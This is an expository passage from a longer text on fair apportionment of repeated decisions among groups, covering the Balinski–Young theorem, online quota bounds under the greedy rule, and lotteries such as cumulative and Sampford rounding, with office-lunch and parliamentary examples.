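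Frege's method has the same problem. In an example from Harrenstein and colleagues, adapted here to an office of twenty, three groups have 8, 3 and 9 members, and each wins one of the first three lunches. If three people leave the first group, one joining the second and two the third, the groups have 5, 4 and 11 members, and the method gives them 1, 0 and 2 of the first three lunches. The second group has grown by a third and the third group by less than a quarter, yet a lunch has moved from the second to the third.

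*Population monotonicity* rules out the clearest cases of this kind. It requires that a state whose population grows or stays the same never loses a seat while a state whose population shrinks or stays the same gains one. The Virginia case and the office example violate only a stricter version, which compares growth rates. By the Balinski–Young theorem, no apportionment method satisfies both quota and population monotonicity.

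The proof by Gölz and colleagues is a few paragraphs long and uses five states, ten seats and three sets of populations. The table gives each state's population, with its quota in brackets.

| Populations | State 1 | States 2 and 3, each | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 824 (8.24) | 44 (0.44) | 44 (0.44) | 44 (0.44) |
| After state 5 grows | 824 (6.99) | 44 (0.37) | 44 (0.37) | 222 (1.88) |
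| After states 2 and 3 shrink | 824 (9.02) | 1 (0.01) | 44 (0.48) | 44 (0.48) |

Population monotonicity implies that if two states' populations do not change, one cannot lose seats while the other gains. The argument relies on this consequence. With the original populations, any method that satisfies quota must give state 1 either eight or nine seats.

Suppose it gives state 1 nine seats. The remaining seat goes to one of the four small states. These have equal populations, so we can label the one that gets the seat state 5. Then let state 5's population grow to 222. By upper quota, state 1 can now have at most seven seats and state 5 at most two. That leaves at least one seat for states 2, 3 and 4, which had none before. So one of these states has gained a seat and state 1 has lost at least two, although neither state's population has changed, which violates population monotonicity.

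Suppose instead that it gives state 1 eight seats. Two seats remain, and by upper quota they must go to two different small states, which we label 4 and 5. Then let states 2 and 3 shrink to a single inhabitant each. By lower quota, state 1 must now have at least nine seats. At most one seat remains, so state 4 or state 5 has lost its seat. State 1 has gained one, and again neither state's population has changed. Both choices fail, so no method can satisfy the two axioms.

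The incompatibility was known long before, but earlier proofs also assumed that a state with more people must get at least as many seats as a state with fewer. When there is only one seat to give, this assumption means that only the largest state can get it, which rules out any lottery that gives smaller states a chance. Gölz and colleagues were designing such lotteries, so they needed a proof without the assumption. Their proof also shows that a deterministic method cannot avoid the incompatibility by favouring some states by name.

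Varshney (2026), in *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment*, proves the theorem for four states rather than five. The argument starts with three seats and populations of 1, 1, 1 and 6. State 4 has a quota of exactly 2, so one of the other three states, which we can call state 1, gets the remaining seat. Varshney then constructs further populations in which the method must choose between states 2 and 3, between 2 and 4, and between 3 and 4, with the two rivals equal in size each time. Population monotonicity requires each of these three states to win both of its contests or lose both. This is impossible, because some state must then win both of its contests and the other two must lose both of theirs, yet one of those two has to win the contest between them.

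With three states the conflict disappears, because the Sainte-Laguë method satisfies both axioms. This method works like D'Hondt but divides by the number of wins plus one half. Varshney's proof for four states compares houses of 3, 5, 8 and 10 seats, whereas the five-state proof keeps ten seats throughout. Nobody seems to know whether four states are enough to produce the conflict when the number of seats is fixed.

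### When the theorem matters for repeated decisions

The table collects the properties of the five methods, as Harrenstein and colleagues report them.

| Method | House monotone | Lower quota | Upper quota | Population monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| D'Hondt | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sainte-Laguë | Yes | Only up to three groups | Only up to three groups | Yes |
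| Frege | Yes | Only up to three groups | Yes | No |
| Quota method | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

When group sizes stay constant, an assistant can use the quota method to keep every group within both bounds after every round. The Balinski–Young theorem, which theorists sometimes present as proof that perfect apportionment is impossible, does not rule this out. The theorem relies on population monotonicity, which compares a method's results for different populations, and there is only one population while nobody joins, leaves or changes their tastes.

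The theorem matters once people compare outcomes across populations. The quota method provides an example if we treat the states in the proof as groups in a large office. It gives the group of 824 nine of the ten rounds with the original populations, and one of the small groups gets the tenth. If that small group grows from 44 to 222 people and the assistant starts over, the large group gets only seven rounds. Another group of 44, which previously got none, now gets one, although its share of the office has fallen from 4.4 to 3.7 percent.

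This is certainly odd, but it is hard to say whom it wrongs. The large group's quota has fallen from 8.24 to 6.99, so it should get seven rounds. The small group's quota is 0.37, so either zero or one win is within bounds. D'Hondt satisfies population monotonicity, but it gave all ten lunches to a group with a claim to eight. That deprived people in the actual office of lunches they had a claim to, whereas the population paradox produces victims only when we compare the office with a different one. When group sizes stay constant, satisfying quota therefore looks more important than population monotonicity.

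The case for population monotonicity is stronger when groups can influence the count. Gölz and colleagues describe a state that understates its population in the census, waits for the seat lottery, and reveals the true figure only if a recount would help. If the method satisfies population monotonicity, the state does best to report its full population from the start. An assistant that learns group sizes by asking people what they like could be gamed in a similar way.

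Some ways of softening the conflict don't suit repeated decisions. Cembrano and colleagues achieve both quota and population monotonicity with a randomized method that lets the total number of seats vary a little. A parliament could perhaps accept an extra seat or two, but people choosing lunch for ten working days have exactly ten decisions to share.

When group sizes change partway through the sequence, even quota alone can be impossible to guarantee. Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Online Proportional Apportionment*, prove that an online method can guarantee global quota under changing shares only if there are at most three groups.

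## When group sizes change and the future is unknown

A group's share of the people concerned can change from round to round, because offices hire people, people go on leave, and not everybody cares about every decision. The share might be 30 percent in one round, 50 percent in the next and zero in the one after. The quota method keeps every group within both bounds only while shares stay constant. Once they change, what a rule can guarantee depends on the number of groups and on whether the decision-maker knows the future shares.

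### Entitlements that arrive round by round

In *Online Proportional Apportionment*, Cembrano and colleagues give each group an *entitlement* in every round, which is either zero or a fraction below 1. The entitlements in a round add up to 1. The decision-maker sees the entitlements for the current round, picks a winner and moves on. The model also allows rounds with several wins, at most one per group. A group's quota is now the sum of its entitlements so far. If group B is 30 percent of the office for five weeks and 50 percent for the next five, its quota after ten weeks is 5 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.

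One of the paper's examples is Indian public institutions, which must reserve fixed shares of their places and jobs for certain groups. They recruit in successive rounds, and the shares rarely come to whole numbers, but the totals over the years should still match the required shares.

When a system's users change, a group's natural entitlement is its share of the people the current decision affects. Newcomers then start with no claim from earlier rounds. A group that leaves for good while it is behind never gets what it was owed.

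The model also assumes that decisions can't be changed later. That is realistic for lunches and for answers people have already acted on, but less so for a rota that someone posts weeks ahead and can still amend. *A Simple Algorithm for Dynamic Carpooling with Recourse* (2024) studies a related problem in which the decision-maker may change a limited number of past decisions whenever a new one arrives.

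Another important assumption is that only a group with a positive entitlement in a round can win it. If all of C's members are on leave in week 6, ordering pizza that week does nothing for them, so it cannot make up for C's earlier losses. The same applies to a system that decides many unrelated questions, since people who never cycle gain little from deciding where the bicycle racks go.

Finally, the entitlements may depend on earlier decisions. The guarantees have to hold even against an imagined opponent, called an *adversary*, who watches each decision and then chooses the next entitlements to do as much damage as possible. A guarantee that holds in this worst case also holds for any pattern of holidays in an office.

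### Four teams and three lunches

An example from Gölz and colleagues shows that global quota can fail even in a simple case. Suppose an office has four teams of three people that want noodles, tacos, pizza and curry respectively. On Monday everyone is in, so each team has an entitlement of 1/4, and the noodle team wins. On Tuesday the noodle team is away, so the other three have entitlements of 1/3 each, and the taco team wins. On Wednesday both of those teams are away, so the pizza and curry teams have entitlements of 1/2 each.

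Only one of them can win on Wednesday. The other ends the day with a quota of 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 13/12, so its lower quota is 1, but it has won no lunches. Choosing different winners on Monday and Tuesday would not have helped if those winners had then left.

If the assistant had known about the absences, it could have ordered pizza on Monday, tacos on Tuesday and curry on Wednesday. The noodle team would have won nothing, but its quota was only 1/4.

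### Why advance knowledge is enough

An offline rule, which knows every round's entitlements in advance, can always satisfy global quota for any number of groups. The proof models the decisions as flow through a network.

One unit of water enters the network for each round and flows to the groups with a positive entitlement in that round. Each group has a pipe from every round to the next, which carries all the water the group has received so far. This pipe must carry at least the group's lower quota and at most its upper quota. If each unit of water divides in proportion to the entitlements, every one of these pipes carries exactly the group's quota, so the flow stays within all the limits.

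That flow can't be used as a lunch plan because it divides each lunch into fractions. But the limits on the pipes are all whole numbers, so by a standard theorem the network also has a flow in whole units. This whole-unit flow assigns each round to a single group, and the limits keep every group within both bounds after every round.

The argument works only if the limits on all the pipes are known before the first decision. An online rule cannot use this information, which is why it can fail in the four-team example.

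### The three-group threshold and the greedy rule

An online rule can guarantee global quota if and only if there are at most three groups. The four-team example shows that no online rule can do so for four or more groups, since any further groups can have entitlements of zero. To prove that it is possible for up to three groups, Cembrano and colleagues use a *greedy* rule. As in Frege's method, the group with the highest balance wins the round and its balance drops by 1, but each group's balance now grows by its entitlement for that round, and only groups with a positive entitlement can win. A positive balance still means that a group is behind its quota. A group's *deviation* is the distance of its balance from zero.

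Under the greedy rule with n groups, no group's deviation exceeds (n − 1)/2. For three groups this limit is 1, and the deviation always stays strictly below it. Wins come in whole numbers, so a group less than one win away from its quota has a win count equal to its quota rounded down or up, as global quota requires. For four groups the limit is 1.5, which is too loose to guarantee this.

The bound predates its application to apportionment. Coppersmith, Nowicki and colleagues (2005) proved it in *The Optimality of the On-Line Greedy Algorithm in Carpool and Chairman Assignment* for a scheduling problem in which the person chosen for a job must be present to do it. They also showed that with more than two groups the greedy rule never quite reaches the limit, and no other online rule has a better worst case.

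### How an adversary pulls groups apart

The proof that no rule can beat (n − 1)/2 uses rounds that concern only two groups. Suppose their balances differ by g, which is less than 1. The adversary gives the group that is further behind an entitlement of (1 − g)/2 and the other (1 + g)/2, which add up to 1 and make the two balances equal. One group then wins and its balance falls by 1, so the balances are exactly 1 apart and their average is the same as before the round. The rule determines which group ends up behind, but not the size of the gap. Cembrano and colleagues call such a round a *splitter*.

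The table shows seven splitters in a row with three groups, rounded to three decimals.

| Round | Balances of the two groups concerned | Their entitlements | All three balances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 and −0.5 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 0.75, 0.125, −0.875 |
| 4 | 0.75 and 0.125 | 0.188 and 0.813 | 0.938, −0.063, −0.875 |
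| 5 | −0.063 and −0.875 | 0.094 and 0.906 | 0.938, 0.031, −0.969 |
| 6 | 0.938 and 0.031 | 0.047 and 0.953 | 0.984, −0.016, −0.969 |
| 7 | −0.016 and −0.969 | 0.023 and 0.977 | 0.984, 0.008, −0.992 |

The outer balances creep towards 1 and −1 but never get there, so all three groups stay within global quota.

With four groups, the adversary can push a balance past 1. Two splitters between separate pairs produce balances of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Splitting each pair of groups with equal balances then gives 1, 0, 0 and −1, and splitting the two groups at 0 gives 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. A sixth splitter, between the groups at 1 and 0.5, leaves one group 1.25 wins behind, putting it below its lower quota. After ten rounds, one group can be 1.375 wins behind and another 1.375 ahead.

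These examples also suggest where the formula comes from. The adversary can always widen the gap between two balances that are less than 1 apart, so it can continue until each balance is at least 1 away from the next. Because the balances always add up to zero, if n balances are spaced exactly 1 apart, the highest is (n − 1)/2 and the lowest is −(n − 1)/2. For four groups, the balances would be 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

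Coppersmith and colleagues make this rigorous by always applying the splitter to the two groups with the closest balances. Each splitter increases the sum of the squared balances by (1 − g²)/2, so either the smallest gap gets arbitrarily close to 1 or the sum of squares grows without limit. In both cases, some group's deviation comes as close to (n − 1)/2 as the adversary likes.

The greedy rule prevents anything worse. The combined balance of the k groups furthest behind can grow only in a round that some other group wins. Under the greedy rule, that winner's balance was at least as high as that of any of the k groups with a stake in the round. Winning lowers its balance by 1, so it ends up at most 1 below any of them. Once the k groups are more than 1 away from all the others, then, the gap cannot widen.

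### What the bound is worth

The limit depends on the number of groups but not the number of rounds, so it matters less as decisions accumulate. For comparison, the last two columns give the quota of a group with an average entitlement.

| Groups | Limit on deviation | As a share of 100 rounds | As a share of 10,000 rounds | Average quota after 100 rounds | Average quota after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
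| 3 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 33.3 | 3,333 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5% | 0.045% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 24.5% | 0.245% | 2 | 200 |

For three groups, this guarantee is excellent from the start. With ten groups, an average group has a quota of 10 wins in the first 100 rounds and is guaranteed at least 6, which is tolerable. Over 10,000 rounds, its quota is 1,000 and it is guaranteed at least 996.

With fifty groups, the guarantee is useless for a long time. An average group has a quota of 2 after 100 rounds, so it could win nothing and still be well within the limit. It isn't guaranteed a single win until about round 1,225. By round 10,000, it is guaranteed at least 176 wins against a quota of 200. A group with 0.1% of the entitlements isn't guaranteed a win until about round 24,500.

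The limit overstates how far the greedy rule can go wrong early on. *The Cube-Root Phenomenon in Online Carpooling* (Bansal, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple argument for rounds that two groups share equally, and it extends to any entitlements. Under the greedy rule, the sum of the squared balances grows by less than 1 in each round, so after T rounds no deviation can exceed √T. With fifty groups and 100 rounds, every deviation must be below 10, while the limit guarantees only that it is below 24.5. A deviation of 10 would still be five times the average quota.

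### Leaky buckets

A small change to the problem gives a far better bound. Suppose n buckets are filled to the same level. In each round, the buckets leak one unit of water in total, and someone then pours one unit back into a bucket of their choice. How far can the level of any bucket fall?

If the person always refills the emptiest of n buckets, no bucket ever falls more than 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n below its starting level, and no other strategy has a better worst case. This sum grows only logarithmically, from about 0.83 for three buckets to 1.93 for ten and 3.5 for fifty, compared with limits of 1, 4.5 and 24.5 for the same numbers of groups.

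Leaks correspond to entitlements and refills to wins, but the person may refill any bucket, even one that has not leaked in that round, while a group without an entitlement cannot win. The adversary can therefore shut out the group that is furthest behind by setting its entitlement to zero. The adversary then creates a second group that is almost as far behind and applies a splitter to the two.

However, lifting the restriction so that an assistant could credit absent teams with a win would still not guarantee global quota for more than three groups. The worst case for four buckets is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12, which is exactly the shortfall in the four-team example. The restriction only determines how large the shortfall can get as the number of groups grows.

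Giving every group some small entitlement in every round seems to be an easy way to avoid the problem. A group with an entitlement of 0.001 may win the round, so the restriction would never apply and the greedy rule would achieve the logarithmic bound.

Whether this is wise depends on the kind of decision. It makes sense for lunch, because everyone in the office eats. With a mixed stream of questions, people who never cycle would sometimes decide where the bicycle racks go because they had lost on something else. Their tally would improve, but they would hardly be better off, and the cyclists would have lost a decision that mattered to them.

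### How much depends on the adversary

Splitters are contrived because their entitlements have to keep matching the current balances, which no holiday calendar will do. In round 6 of the three-group table, for example, the entitlements have to be about 0.047 and 0.953.

The four-team example is less contrived, because it only requires a team to stop taking part once it has won. This could happen without malice, for instance if people turn up until they get what they want and then lose interest.

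A team could also fall below its lower quota by chance. Suppose someone draws the absences at random before the week starts. Whatever rule the assistant uses, the first team to go away is Monday's winner with probability 1/4, and the next is Tuesday's winner with probability 1/3. Both happen with probability 1/12, or about 8 percent, and when they do, some team must fall below its lower quota. With fifty groups, twelve separate sets of four could go through the same three rounds, and the chance of at least one failure rises to about 65 percent. So a system with many groups is likely to miss a lower quota now and then, though in this example only by one win.

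Larger deviations are much less likely if nobody is trying to cause them. Most of the evidence comes from a special case called the *carpool problem*, where two people share each ride and one of them has to drive. Here, that means each round concerns two groups, each with an entitlement of 1/2. An adversary can still cause large deviations in this case. Coppersmith and colleagues cite a lower bound of (n − 1)/4 on the worst deviation for n groups, which is 12.25 for fifty groups.

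But Bansal and colleagues prove that the greedy rule's worst deviation grows only as the cube root of the number of rounds, then levels off at a value proportional to n. Until it levels off, an adversary needs about eight times as many rounds to double the deviation.

If each round's pair is drawn at random from all the groups, the greedy rule does far better. Its expected deviation is then proportional to log log n, according to a result that *Carpooling in Social Networks* (Fiat, Karlin and colleagues, 2016) attributes to earlier work by Ajtai and others. This function grows very slowly, roughly doubling between fifty groups and a million.

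Random draws help less if groups meet only certain rivals. Fiat and colleagues show that if groups in a line meet only their neighbours, the greedy rule's expected deviation grows somewhat faster, at least in proportion to the cube root of log n / log log n. *Online Carpooling using Expander Decompositions* (2020) gives a different algorithm for random pairs from any fixed network of rivals. Its deviation is very likely to stay within some power of log(groups × rounds).

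An *oblivious* adversary knows the rule but must fix the whole sequence in advance, so it falls between random draws and an adversary who watches each choice. This restriction makes a large difference if the rule uses chance, but none if the rule is deterministic, because the adversary can then predict every choice. *Online Carpooling Against an Oblivious Adversary* (Lei, 2026) proves that when two groups share each round equally, a randomized rule can very probably keep every deviation after T rounds within a constant times the cube root of log T, however many groups there are.

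The theorem has limited practical value for now. The proof only rules out gaps of 300 or more between the rounds a group has won and those it has lost. The greedy rule never lets this gap exceed n, so it has the better guarantee when there are fewer than 300 groups. Lei also proves only that suitable probabilities exist, and leaves open whether anyone can compute them efficiently.

A more practical result is that a group with few rivals can stay close to its quota, however many groups the system serves. If the assistant keeps a separate record for each pair of groups and lets the two take turns winning the rounds they share, each pair's record is never more than half a win out of balance. A group with four rivals is therefore at most two wins from its quota. Naor makes a similar observation about an earlier algorithm, in which each participant's deviation depends only on how many others they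 meet.

The greedy rule lacks this property. Fiat and colleagues show that its worst case still grows with the total number of groups, even if each has only two rivals, as long as the network connects them all and ties are broken unfavorably. This happens because the rule compares overall balances, which lets an imbalance in one part of the network spread to the rest. For a system whose disputes mostly recur between the same pairs of groups, taking turns is simpler and safer.

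These results on random and oblivious sequences all assume that two groups share each round equally. For rounds with many groups and unequal entitlements, Cembrano and colleagues leave open how much smaller the deviations become when the entitlements follow known probabilities or an adversary must fix them in advance.

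## Giving each group a proportional chance: lotteries and randomized rounding

With four or more groups, an online assistant cannot guarantee global quota. But it can provide expected proportionality by holding a lottery, no matter how many groups there are or how their sizes change.

### Drawing a name each round

The simplest lottery draws a staff member's name each week, independently of earlier draws. Over 100 rounds, a group with a 20 percent share wins 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. In about one such series in thirty, the group wins fewer than 12 times or more than 28.

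The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds it is 40, which is 2 percent of the group's quota, compared with 20 percent after 100 rounds. So the group's proportion of wins tends to get closer to its proportional share, but its number of wins tends to move further from its quota, and the method does nothing to correct this. The greedy rule keeps each of ten groups within 4.5 wins of its quota, however many rounds there are.

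Long losing runs are also more likely than they seem. The probability that the group loses any given 20 rounds in a row is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1 percent. But a series of 100 rounds has 81 places where such a run could begin, so the probability of at least one such run is between 18 and 19 percent.

Under this lottery, the probability that even a small group has won nothing by the time its quota reaches q is at most e^(−q), regardless of the number of groups or the order in which entitlements arrive. For a quota of 5, that is less than 1 percent. By contrast, with fifty groups, the greedy rule's guarantee still allows a group to have no wins at a quota of 24.

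Lotteries are also less sensitive to small errors in counting people. New York lost its 27th seat in the House of Representatives after the 2020 census and would have kept it with 89 more residents. Gölz and colleagues calculate that under a proportional lottery, those 89 people would have changed the state's expected number of seats by 0.0001. Similarly, if an assistant used a lottery and estimated group sizes from incomplete ballots, small errors would have little effect on each group's expected share of decisions.

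### Language models as lotteries

Some language models already come close to running such a lottery. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect a range of views. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer. A *steerable* model adopts whatever perspective its users or developers choose. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives a mix of answers that matches a population's.

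An Overton-pluralistic assistant could list every reasonable lunch, but someone would still have to pick one. A distributionally pluralistic assistant can pick one itself by sampling. If 20 percent of the staff want pizza, it orders pizza with 20 percent probability. Sampling afresh each week is the same as running the independent lottery, so it has the same drift and losing runs.

Researchers often measure distributional pluralism with opinion surveys. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used benchmarks. A good score on such a benchmark shows that a model's answers match the population's on each question, but not how many times in a row one group will lose.

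*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls distributional pluralism a descriptive approach. That seems right, because a model that reproduces the spread of opinion in a population describes that population. But using the model's sampled answers to make decisions turns sampling into a voting rule, and that rule can be unfair even if the model describes the population accurately.

### One random offset for two groups

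Expected proportionality fixes each group's chance in every round but leaves open how the rounds depend on each other. In 2004 the mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett used this freedom to design a lottery for parliamentary seats that always gives each party its quota rounded down or up. Statisticians call the technique *systematic sampling*. Cembrano and colleagues apply it to repeated decisions between two groups:

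1. Before the first round, draw a random number between 0 and 1, called the offset. This is the starting value of a running sum.
2. In each round, add the first group's current entitlement to the sum.
3. If the sum reaches or passes a whole number, the first group wins the round. Otherwise, the second group wins.

Suppose group B is 30 percent of the office and everyone else wants noodles. With an offset of 0.45, the sum rises to 0.75 in round 1 and 1.05 in round 2, so B wins round 2. The table shows B's wins over ten rounds for three offsets.

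| Offset | Rounds that B wins |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4, 7 and 10 |
| 0.45 | 2, 6 and 9 |
| 0.85 | 1, 4 and 8 |

B wins round 1 only if the offset is at least 0.7, which happens 30 percent of the time, and similar reasoning applies to every later round. B's total is always its quota plus the offset, rounded down, so it equals the quota rounded either down or up. The other group wins the remaining rounds, so its total is also its own quota rounded down or up. The method requires no knowledge of later rounds and still works if B's share changes.

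A group with a constant share of 20 percent wins one of the first five rounds, chosen at random, and every fifth round after that. It gets exactly 20 rounds out of 100 and never loses more than four in a row.

However, the group's chance is 20 percent only to someone who does not yet know the offset. Once the group has won a round, everyone can work out that it will lose the next four and win the fifth.

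### Planning a lottery for many groups

With more than two groups, the assistant cannot give each one its own offset, because two groups might then win the same round while nobody wins another. If the groups are all the same size, it can instead have them take turns in a random order. With three groups, for example, it can shuffle their names every three rounds and let each win once in that order. Each group then has a one-in-three chance in every round, and its total always stays within global quota.

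Unequal groups are harder, because a lottery that looks correct now can make it impossible to be correct later. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, four groups have shares of 45, 25, 15 and 15 percent. After three rounds, their quotas are 1.35, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.45. The following lottery over the first three rounds gives every group its quota on average:

| Probability | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
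|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After round 4, group 2's quota is exactly 1, so if the last row came up, group 2 must win round 4 and group 1 stays on one win. Group 1's quota is then 1.8, so it can have at most two wins in the other rows. Its average is at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75, which is below its quota. To avoid this, the assistant has to consider round 4 when it chooses the probabilities for the first three rounds.

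Gölz and colleagues devised *cumulative rounding*, which handles all the rounds together. It starts from a table of every group's chance in every round, plus extra entries that track whether each running total will be rounded down or up. It then repeatedly picks a chain of entries that are still fractions, raises every second one and lowers the others by the same amount. A weighted coin flip determines which entries go up and which go down, with the weights chosen so that no entry changes on average. Eventually every entry is 0 or 1, and the table shows which group wins each round.

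With two equal groups, A and B, and two rounds, this amounts to a single coin toss that decides whether A wins round 1 and B wins round 2, or the reverse. Each group has an even chance of winning any given round and is certain to win exactly one.

Cumulative rounding gives each group its exact chance in every round and satisfies global quota for any number of groups. The assistant must know all the entitlements in advance, but if shares are constant, it does not need to know how many rounds there will be. In the ten-person office, every quota is a whole number after ten lunches, so the assistant can plan ten lunches at a time, with a new draw for each plan. Group C, with a 20 percent share, wins exactly one lunch in each block of five, so it can lose at most eight in a row.

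Gölz and colleagues suggest using the method for the European Commission, where each of the 27 member states has one commissioner. The political scientists Buchstein and Hein had proposed reducing the commission to 15 members and holding a weighted lottery every five years to choose which states would send one. Small states would get more than their proportional weight. Buchstein and colleagues later simulated this with independent lotteries and found that it would take 150 years to reach a 99 percent probability that every state had sent at least one commissioner.

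In the simulation, even the smallest states have a chance of about 0.187 in each lottery, so their quota grows by about 2.06 over 11 lotteries. Under cumulative rounding, a state's total before those lotteries is at most its quota rounded up, and its total after them is at least its new quota rounded down. Because the quota grows by more than 2, the state must gain at least one commissioner, so no state could go through 55 years of lotteries without being picked. Every state would send its first commissioner within 30 years, because six lotteries bring even the smallest states' quota to 1.12.

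The largest states' weights entitle them to more than one commissioner at a time, but Buchstein and Hein allow each state at most one. The organisers would have to adjust the weights, enlarge the commission or let some states send two people.

### When later rounds are unknown

If the assistant doesn't know future entitlements, it can satisfy both global quota and expected proportionality only if there are at most three groups. With more groups, even a lottery can't satisfy global quota. Cembrano and colleagues proved that a lottery can satisfy both properties with three groups.

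One of their examples shows the difficulty. In round 1, three groups have entitlements of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In round 2, the first group is away and the other two have entitlements of 0.8 and 0.2. The second group's quota over the two rounds is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so it must have won at least one of them.

The third group should win round 2 with a probability of 20 percent. But the second group has to win round 2 if the first or third group won round 1, which happens 70 percent of the time. The third group can therefore win round 2 only if the second group won round 1, which happens the other 30 percent of the time. In that case, the third group's chance must be two thirds.

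To find such probabilities, the assistant has to track what could have happened in earlier draws as well as what did. Cembrano and colleagues do this by solving a new network flow problem in each round. The flow runs from each situation that earlier draws might have produced to the groups that may win next.

With four or more groups and an unknown future, the assistant has to choose between keeping each group's chance exact and limiting how far the totals drift from proportional shares. Independent draws keep the chances exact but let the totals drift. The greedy rule limits the drift but doesn't guarantee any group a particular chance.

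### Groups that grow

Choosing at random among methods does not avoid the Balinski–Young theorem, but a lottery that gives up quota can combine population monotonicity with expected proportionality. Gölz and colleagues construct one using *Poisson processes*, which produce events at random moments, like the clicks of a Geiger counter.

Each group gets its own random series of clicks, all at the same average rate. The method divides each click's time by the size of its group, so larger groups' clicks tend to come sooner. It then sorts all the clicks by time. The group with the first click wins round 1, the group with the second wins round 2, and so on.

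Suppose group C's first click comes at time 0.9. With two members, its adjusted time is 0.45. If a third person joins, the adjusted time falls to 0.3, and C may move ahead of other groups. Growth can only make a group's clicks earlier, and shrinkage can only make them later, so a growing group can't lose a round while a shrinking group gains one.

For any fixed group sizes, the Poisson method has exactly the same probabilities as drawing a name each week, so it has the same drift. It adds a consistent way to recalculate the results if someone corrects the group sizes after the draw. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether a better version could also guarantee lower quota or upper quota.

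### Groups that form alliances

Groups with similar tastes may care about how many rounds they win in total. Expected proportionality fixes the average of that total but not the probability that it reaches a particular number, such as a majority of the rounds.

Correa, Gölz and colleagues (2024) show in *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* how this can go wrong under Grimmett's method. For more than two parties, the method first gives each party its quota rounded down. It then lays the fractional remainders end to end, shifts the line by a random offset, and gives an extra seat to each party whose segment contains a whole number.

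Their example is an invented island with 1,100 voters, 11 seats and six parties. Three left-wing parties are sure of three seats between them, three right-wing parties are sure of five, and the lottery decides the other three. The left needs all three for a majority. At first it has no chance of getting them, because two left-wing segments lie so close together that they can't both contain a whole number. After 60 voters switch from a left-wing party to right-wing ones, the segments change and the left has a 10 percent chance of a majority. The same thing could happen if an assistant used this lottery to divide eleven rounds among six groups.

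*Sampford rounding*, a sampling technique from the 1960s, avoids this paradox. It works as follows:

1. Give each group its quota rounded down. Let k be the number of rounds left over and r the fractional part of a group's quota.
2. Draw one group, with each group's probability equal to r/k.
3. Draw k − 1 more groups independently, with probabilities proportional to r/(1 − r). The same group may come up again.
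4. If all k groups are different, each gets one extra round. If not, go back to step 2.

Suppose three groups share four rounds and have quotas of 0.9, 0.9 and 2.2. The third group gets two rounds straight away, which leaves two rounds to assign and fractional parts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Each group should get one of the remaining rounds with a probability equal to its fractional part. Sampford rounding achieves this by picking the first two groups together with a probability of 80 percent and each of the other two pairs with a probability of 10 percent. Tossing a weighted coin for each group, and repeating all the tosses until exactly two groups win, would give the third group an extra round only about 5 percent of the time instead of 20 percent.

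With three groups and two extra rounds, only these probabilities would be correct. With more groups, many lotteries give each one the right chance, and the choice among them affects alliances. Correa and colleagues therefore proposed a further axiom, *threshold monotonicity*. If no group in an alliance has its quota decreased and no group outside it has its quota increased, the alliance's chance of winning at least t rounds must not fall, for any t. They conjectured that Sampford rounding satisfies this axiom, and Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) proved it in *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity*.

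The axiom has to count all the rounds an alliance wins, including the guaranteed ones. Suppose the first two groups in the example are allies and the quotas change to 1.03, 0.92 and 2.05. The probability that both allies get an extra round falls from 80 percent to zero, because only one extra round is left. But the first group now has a guaranteed round, and the alliance's chance of winning at least two rounds rises from 80 to 95 percent.

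The proof gradually changes the old quotas into the new ones and tracks the alliance's chance of reaching each threshold. While the quotas stay between whole numbers, only outcomes that leave the alliance exactly one round short could lower this chance, and a positive effect always offsets them. When a quota crosses a whole number, a random round becomes guaranteed or a guaranteed round becomes random, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

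A stronger version of the axiom compares an alliance in which no member's quota falls with one in which no member's quota rises, while other groups' quotas may change in any way. It requires the prospects of at least one of the two alliances to move in the expected direction. Aziz and colleagues prove that with seven or more groups, no lottery can satisfy this stronger version together with quota and expected proportionality.

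Sampford rounding has a drawback for decisions that come one at a time. None of the lotteries Correa and colleagues study is house monotone, so an assistant can use them to decide how many of the next ten rounds each group wins, but not to extend the series one round at a time. The assistant would also need a separate way to order those ten rounds. If the running total matters more than alliances, cumulative rounding is more suitable.

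### Is a chance of winning a share of influence?

All these lotteries rest on the assumption that a group has had its fair share of influence if it had a proportional chance of deciding. Saunders (2010) defends a version of this view in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. He considers *lottery voting*, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome. The name comes from Amar (1984), who proposed the method for electing representatives.

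Saunders imagines a society where three quarters of the people always prefer the cheaper option and one quarter prefer the more beautiful one. Over four such decisions, majority rule gives the larger group all four. A coin toss for each decision would give each group two on average, which is more than the smaller group's share. If each decision instead follows a ballot drawn at random, the smaller group can expect to win one, in proportion to its size.

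His main argument is about influence more than results. If five people out of nine always vote together, the other four never affect a decision under majority rule, even if they sometimes like the outcome. When a random ballot decides, each of the nine has an equal chance of being decisive, so a minority that has lost every vote so far still has a real chance of winning the next one.

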